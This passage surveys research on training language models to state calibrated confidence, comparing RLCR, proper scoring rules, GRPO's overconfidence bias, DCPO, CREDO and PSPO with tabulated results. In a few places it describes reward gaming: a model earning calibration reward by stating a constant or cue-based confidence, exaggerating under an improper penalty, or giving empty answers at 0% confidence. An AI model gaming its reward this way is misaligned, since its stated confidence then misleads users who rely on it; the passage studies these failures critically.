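Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

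| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right/wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right/wrong reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Right/wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
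| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. After training on the right/wrong reward alone, the model's stated confidence was 90% to 100% for almost every answer and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The answer-probability row uses the same model but takes the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Because the model reasons first, these probabilities were far too high, but they had the best AUROC of any method on HotpotQA. Training on right/wrong rewards had therefore left useful information in them, and a developer could correct much of the overconfidence on HotpotQA with a temperature. On the other six datasets the AUROC fell to 0.60, which a temperature couldn't improve.

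The classifier is a second copy of the base model, trained with the log loss to predict whether an answer is right. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but worse elsewhere, and it requires running two large models.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while the average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the model trained on right/wrong rewards to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

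RLCR also improved calibration on other tasks and models, though sometimes by less. In training on mathematics problems, using RLCR instead of the right/wrong reward reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Five scoring rules for real forecasts

When a model forecasts an event that someone else has chosen, it can't improve its score by picking a different answer. So the reward needs no bonus for correctness, and the log score is as safe as any other proper rule.

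In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compare five strictly proper rules in this setting. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. Each question came with articles published before a cutoff date, and its outcome was settled after that date. They tested the models on 965 other questions.

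Two of the five rules come from the beta family. Like the exam scores, these rules average over thresholds. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to low thresholds and Beta(8,8) to thresholds near 50%.

| Rule used as the reward | Mean log score | Mean squared error | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
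| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (before training) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with any of the rules improved the forecasts. For comparison, always stating 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved "yes", would give a squared error of 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it gives little incentive to distinguish a 5% chance from a 20% chance, and most of the events were unlikely.

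The other four rules differ too little to be ranked from a single training run each. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained models lost their lead in squared error and AUROC. Their squared error averaged 0.1662, against 0.1651 for the log-trained models, and AUROC was the same for both. The log-trained models had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), but one of the three had a higher ECE than the best Brier-trained model.

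One difference did persist across the three seeds. In a statistical model that separates sources of forecasting error, the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained forecasts had less bias and less random variation. Someone who averages many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier reward, because averaging reduces random variation but can't add missing information. All the rules used the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

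### How a training step can undo a proper score

A proper reward helps only if the training algorithm preserves its incentives. As the gene experiment showed, GRPO can make a model overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec isolated this effect in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities.

The experiment used 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen probability of "yes". A minimal model learned a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the log score as its reward.

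| Training algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |

With the division, the model stated 99% whenever a category's true chance was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these forecasts will be off by about 0.24 on average, which matches the result. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, so the problem didn't show up in the model's accuracy.

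Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation, and both produced calibrated forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the training signal for a Brier reward and found that the division favoured overconfident forecasts in the same way. Damani et al., Tan et al. and Turtel et al. all left the division out of their main experiments.

### Training answers and confidence separately

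Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict in training. They prove that when a model is overconfident but still tends to be more confident when it is right, the update that best raises accuracy works against the one that best reduces calibration error. Training can lower the model's average confidence by making its most confident solutions less frequent, but those solutions are also the most likely to be right, so accuracy falls too.

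The proof is a weaker argument against RLCR than it sounds. It derives how to improve calibration while holding the model's accuracy fixed, although raising accuracy would also reduce overconfidence. A model can also state a lower confidence without changing its solution. The reward is highest for the best answer with an honest confidence, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict at the optimum. A conflict during training could still make it slower or less stable.

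Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the two parts of a reply separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the right/wrong reward, and the stated confidence tokens receive only a calibration reward. A model then has no incentive to give a wrong answer in order to look calibrated, whichever scoring rule the developer uses.

DCPO compares the stated confidence with a blend of two numbers: whether this answer was right, and the share of the group's answers that were right. The second number varies less by chance. The penalty is the absolute difference from this blend, which isn't a proper score. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are right, the blend weights both numbers equally, and the model can't tell which answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating 70% gives an average error of 0.21, whereas stating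 85% gives 0.15, so the model does better by exaggerating. With a squared difference, stating 70% would be best.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the same methods again in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, with three random seeds for each method. Both studies used Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE calculated from the model's stated confidence.

| Study and task | Right/wrong reward | RLCR | DCPO |
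|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues, seven mathematics tests | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, four programming tests | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

In all three comparisons, RLCR was slightly less accurate than the right/wrong reward and DCPO was more accurate than RLCR. This supports the claim that a joint reward somewhat reduces accuracy. RLCR had the lower ECE in both newer comparisons, so the evidence doesn't show that separation improves calibration.

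Damani and colleagues had also applied a Brier reward only to the uncertainty analysis and stated confidence of a model trained on right/wrong rewards. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC only 0.53, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already sharpened by right/wrong rewards may be a poor starting point. When they applied the Brier reward to the whole reply, with no reward for correctness, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

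Fan and colleagues object to having the model write its confidence as a number. In their tests, models trained with RLCR and DCPO used only a few values, so right and wrong answers often had the same stated confidence. As in ConfTuner, the squared error also pushes the model toward one value.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens that stand for high and low confidence. It divides the probability of the high-confidence token by the sum of the two tokens' probabilities, which can give any value between 0 and 1. Since the model doesn't sample this number, training can adjust the weights directly to reduce the number's squared error, as in supervised learning. In one mathematics run, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from another feature, which concentrates training on answers whose correctness the model failed to predict. Without it,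 accuracy was 72.1%.

With CREDO, a user who wants to act only on answers above a certain confidence level can also set that level much more precisely. On mathematics, it offered 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. But the confidence no longer appears in the text, so the software has to read the token probabilities and pass the result on.

### A report of a belief or a learned habit

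A model could earn much of the calibration reward without assessing its own answers. For example, it could always state its average accuracy on the training task. RLCR taught more than this, since stating a constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5 and RLCR's was 0.69. A model could also state low confidence whenever a question lacks a relevant paragraph, which would work on the altered HotpotQA questions.

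RLCR's results on other tasks are evidence against that explanation. Its average AUROC on the six other datasets was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA, even though trivia and mathematics questions have no source paragraphs that could be missing. The model must have learned signs of error that apply more widely.

Damani and colleagues also found that the model's stated confidence usually changed little when it assessed the same solution 16 times, but changed noticeably more across 16 new solutions to the same question. The model was therefore responding to the particular solution as well as to the type of question.

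The level of confidence transferred much less well than the ranking. The ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere. Consistency checks gave a similar result. A model's confidences in contradictory answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks, though still lower than those of the model trained on right/wrong rewards.

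A low ECE on a single new task can also be a coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model trained on right/wrong rewards looked well calibrated because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. It stated equally high confidence on tasks where it was usually wrong.

Even on a familiar task, the stated number is a forecast of whether the grader will accept the answer. The HotpotQA grader accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. If a model assigned 100% probability to an answer being true but a 20% probability to the reference wording it differently, it would maximise its expected reward by stating 80%. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can affect trained confidence in this way.

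Someone who uses such a model on a new kind of question can trust its ranking of answers more than the percentages it states. If they have a sample of questions with known answers, they can use Platt scaling to correct the percentages.

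## Scoring the distribution of sampled answers during reinforcement learning

RLCR trains a model to state its uncertainty but still rewards it for giving the same best answer every time. The alternative is to train the model to give each answer as often as it believes that answer is correct. In the word-problem example, with beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model would answer A in 60% of samples, B in 30% and C in 10%. Anyone who samples several replies can then see the uncertainty. Later training can also reinforce B or C, because the model still samples them.

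### Correctness minus the model's own probability

A simple reward scores the distribution of sampled answers. The model samples an answer and earns 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that answer. A right answer with a probability of 0.6 earns 0.4, and a wrong one with a probability of 0.3 earns −0.3.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short derivation and credit the observation to an open-source project by Anthony Maio. Let q(a) be the probability of answer a, and let c(a) be 1 if a is right and 0 if it is wrong. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction that raises ln q(a) for the sampled answer, in proportion to its reward. If ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the weights, the average update is

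Σ q(a) [c(a) − q(a)] ∇ln q(a) = Σ [c(a) − q(a)] ∇q(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [q(a) − c(a)]²

The first step uses q ∇ln q = ∇q. The result is half the gradient of the Brier score, so on average the training follows a strictly proper rule.

To check this, suppose the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and A is right. The average reward is 0.14. The average push on each answer's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and 0.14.

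| Answer | Probability | Reward | Average push on the logit | Slope of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.156 | 0.312 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.132 | −0.264 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.024 | −0.048 |

Each push is half the slope, as the derivation says.

Across the word problems, which the model can't tell apart, A is right 60% of the time, so the average reward for answering A is 0.6 − q(A). The average is 0.3 − q(B) for B and 0.1 − q(C) for C. When q is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), these averages are −0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, so training moves probability away from A. The three averages are equal only when q is the honest distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

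The model's own probability has to count exactly once. Fan shows that any other multiple makes the objective improper.

| Multiple of q(a) subtracted | Best answer distribution (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary reward) | (1, 0, 0) |
| ½ | (0.800, 0.200, 0) |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| 2 | (0.467, 0.317, 0.217) |

The training program must also treat the reward as a fixed number. If it included the effect of the weights on the q(a) inside the reward, it would count that term twice and produce the result in the last row.

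### Models that choose from a list

The reward is easiest to compute for typed decision models such as Jev. The user supplies a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating text. Its developer, TypeSafe, calls Jev's training "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the method.

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested this reward on a decision model with 1.4 billion parameters. After 200 steps of supervised training, the model sampled 32 answers to each question from its own distribution and learned only from their rewards. The comparison model continued supervised training on the sum of the log and Brier losses.

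| Measure | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC for telling questions with the key evidence from those without it | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Unanswerable questions given a confident answer | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The ECE was lower in all three repetitions, but the model became slightly worse at detecting missing evidence. Because the supervised loss included a log term and the reward did not, the differences may come from the scoring rule as well as from reinforcement learning.

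When developers know the right answer to every training question, they have little reason to use the reward. Antunes and colleagues point out that training directly on a scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is useful when developers see only the result of the action the model took. For example, a legal office that sends a letter to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right. The reward still works in such cases because it depends only on the sampled answer.

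*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) tested another open recipe on biomedical questions. The recipe adds random noise to the logits, rewards the noisy forecasts with proper scores, and also trains with cross-entropy. Accuracy was 2.5 to 3.0 points lower than with cross-entropy alone. Most of the drop seems to come from dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, which amplified the noise in this recipe. A corrected version recovered most of the accuracy, but after temperature scaling, no method was clearly better calibrated than cross-entropy. A proper reward may therefore offer no practical advantage over a supervised loss, even though it has the right optimum.

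### Estimating the Brier score by counting

When a model reasons before answering, q(a) can't be computed directly, because many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer and summing all their probabilities is infeasible. Counting how often samples agree avoids this sum, as in the two-sample estimate from *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, give the version for any number of samples. Their estimate of the Brier score plus 1 is twice the share of samples that are right, minus the share of pairs that agree. If eight samples contain five As, two Bs and one C, and A is right, then 11 of the 28 pairs agree (ten pairs of As and one pair of Bs), so the estimate is 2 × 5/8 − 11/28 = 0.857. Summing the squares of the observed shares would give an agreement term of 0.469 instead of 0.393. This overstates agreement on average because it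 counts each sample as agreeing with itself.

Cheng and colleagues work for FLock.io, which makes the model. They report that the model beat Jev on 68 recorded questions. We can't conclude much about the products from so few questions, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The estimate follows from algebra and doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

### Why samples can't supply the log score

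The log score is hard to estimate from a few samples, even though it depends only on the probability of the right answer. If that probability is 0.1, eight samples will all miss the right answer 43% of the time, and the logarithm of its observed share is then minus infinity.

With a fixed number of samples G, no finite estimate of the log score can be unbiased for all answer probabilities. The chance of any particular set of results is a polynomial in those probabilities, of degree at most G, so the average of any finite estimate based on the results is too. That average stays finite as the probability q of the right answer falls to zero, but the log score goes to minus infinity, so the two can't match for every q. Fan notes that the gradient of the log score, which contains 1/q, has the same problem. The Brier score is a polynomial of degree two, so two samples are enough to estimate it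 without bias.

The log score can be estimated without bias if the number of samples isn't fixed. The method that van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) present in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* keeps sampling until the first match. If the first match is sample number K, the estimate is

−[1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)]

For example, a first match on the fourth sample gives −1.83, and a match on the first gives 0. The term 1/k enters the sum when the first k samples all miss, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The average is therefore the full series for ln q that MaxRL cuts short. However, the method takes 1/q samples on average, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 needs about 1,000. If the probability is zero, the sampling never stops.

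None of this affects pretraining, where the softmax gives the exact probability of the next token. The log score is hard to use during reinforcement learning only because the probability of a final answer is unknown.

### Fan's training method

Fan's Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO) applies the reward to reasoning models. Ordinary reward training is equivalent to training on half the Brier score plus a sharpening term. Subtracting the model's own probability of the sampled answer from the reward removes that term. PSPO estimates this probability as the share of the other samples in the group that gave the same answer.

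This estimate causes a problem when the program subtracts the group's average reward to reduce noise, as GRPO does. Each sample also counts towards the agreement of every other sample that matches it, so subtracting the average cancels too much of the agreement penalty. With G samples, sharpening returns with a weight of 1/(G − 1), which is 14% for a group of eight. For a group of two, the method becomes ordinary reward training. Gan and colleagues avoid this because their model gives exact probabilities, so subtracting the average only rescales the update.

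Fan corrects the bias by scaling the two parts separately. If r is a sample's correctness and s is the share of the other samples that agree with it, the training signal is

[G/(G − 1)] (r − average r) − [G/(G − 2)] (s − average s)

For the same eight samples, with A right, the signals are as follows. The ordinary signal is the first part alone.

| Answer | Samples | Share of the other seven that agree | Ordinary signal | PSPO signal |
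|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 5 | 0.571 | +0.43 | +0.19 |
| B | 2 | 0.143 | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.19 |

PSPO penalizes more common wrong answers more heavily. McCutcheon objected that the Brier score depends on how a forecast divides probability among the wrong answers, but Fan treats this as an advantage. In samples from several models, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the wrong samples on between 41% and 94% of the problems that had any.

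The same dependence provides a signal when every sample is wrong. Suppose one wrong answer has probability 0.60 and eight others have 0.05 each. The model learns nothing from this question under ordinary reward training, whereas PSPO gives the common answer −0.22 and each of the others +0.33. This encourages the model to try other answers, but it doesn't favour those more likely to be right.

PSPO uses this signal for about the first 80% of training. It then gradually restores the sharpening term to full weight, so that training ends with the ordinary reward and the model concentrates on its best answers.

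### Results in simulation

Fan has tested PSPO only in the small simulations described earlier, which involve no language model. The table covers the version in which the simulated model is slow to learn the features that identify exceptions to the usual answer. The results are averages of three runs on 4,000 test problems. "Lost" means the right answer started out as a minority answer and its probability then fell below 1%.

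| Method | One sample | One sample at temperature 0.6 | Most likely answer | pass@16 | Minority answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.9% | 78.1% | 78.7% | 0.866 | 21% |
| MaxRL, 8 samples | 75.9% | 79.4% | 81.6% | 0.961 | 2% |
| PSPO, first stage only | 72.3% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 0.978 | 0% |
| PSPO, both stages | 75.4% | 78.8% | 80.8% | 0.958 | 2% |

The first stage kept every minority answer likely enough to be sampled and raised pass@16 from 0.866 to 0.978. The model's most likely answer also became more accurate, because the model still had examples to learn the exceptions from. GRPO suppressed some of the right answers before the model could learn when to give them.

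MaxRL matched or slightly beat the two-stage version of PSPO on every measure in the table, even though MaxRL's objective isn't proper. PSPO's first stage had a clearer advantage when the exceptions had no recognisable features, with a pass@16 of 0.903, compared with 0.718 for MaxRL and 0.645 for GRPO. But restoring the sharpening term lowered PSPO's pass@16 to 0.708.

The final stage also has to keep checking whether answers are right. When Fan sharpened the distribution without this check, the accuracy of the most likely answer in the slow-learning simulation fell from 82.1% to 71.2%.

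These simulations show that the method does what the theory predicts when sharpening is much faster than learning, but sharpening may not be that much faster in large language models.

### What honest sampling costs

A user who takes one sample gets a correct answer less often from an honest model than from one that always gives the most likely answer. In the word-problem example, a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. An honest model answers A 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. The same holds for B at 30% and C at 10%, so its accuracy is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%.

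Taking the most frequent of several samples recovers most of this loss.

| How the honest model's answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 46% |
| Most frequent of 5 | 52% |
| Most frequent of 16 | 57% |
| Most likely answer, if known | 60% |

Fan's simulation without recognisable exceptions shows the same pattern. PSPO's first stage was right in 46.6% of single samples, compared with 64.4% for GRPO. When Fan took each model's most likely answer, the two were almost equal, at 64.3% and 64.4%. Lowering the temperature also helps and requires no extra computation. In the slow-learning simulation, a temperature of 0.6 closed most of the gap between PSPO's first stage and GRPO.

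*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* describes another way to sharpen a distribution using only samples. The method draws two samples, keeps the answer if they agree, and otherwise starts again. This squares the probabilities and rescales them, which is the same as sampling the answers at temperature 0.5. In the example, A's share rises to 78% and accuracy to 53%, and each answer takes 4.3 samples on average.

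All methods that count agreement need answers that a program can group, and essays and proofs are hard to group. Voting also can't help with problems that contain a catch. The honest model can produce B for them, but A will still win the vote until the model can recognise the catch.

### Several answers in one reply

Instead of drawing many samples, a user could ask for a list of possible answers with a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason once and then write such a list. One example reply to a patient's symptoms lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

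The reward is the number of right answers on the list minus the average squared error of the stated probabilities. If a list of K answers includes one with probability p of being right, and the model states that probability honestly, the answer adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model does best to list its K most likely answers and gains nothing by including one it is certain is wrong. Because the model now expresses its uncertainty in the text of its reply, a perfectly trained model could write the same list every time. Its samples would then agree even though its stated probabilities were honest.

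Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers. They compared the list with three separate samples from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer. The tasks were medical diagnosis (where several diagnoses can count as right), HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs removed, and short programming problems. Each cell gives the result for the three separate samples, then for the list.

| Task | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of a single answer | Tokens used |
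|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65, 0.77 | 55%, 43% | 1,378, 510 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22, 0.27 | 17%, 19% | 1,782, 622 |
| Programming | 0.89, 1.38 | 27%, 48% | 518, 251 |

The lists contained more right answers on all three tasks and used less than half as many tokens. On diagnosis, though, the first answer in the list, which counts as its single answer, was 12 points less accurate than a single sample from the model trained to give one answer. One possible reason is that the reward counts right answers wherever they appear, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to put the best one first. The list would suit someone who wants a range of diagnoses to investigate, but someone who will act on only one would do better with the single-answer model.
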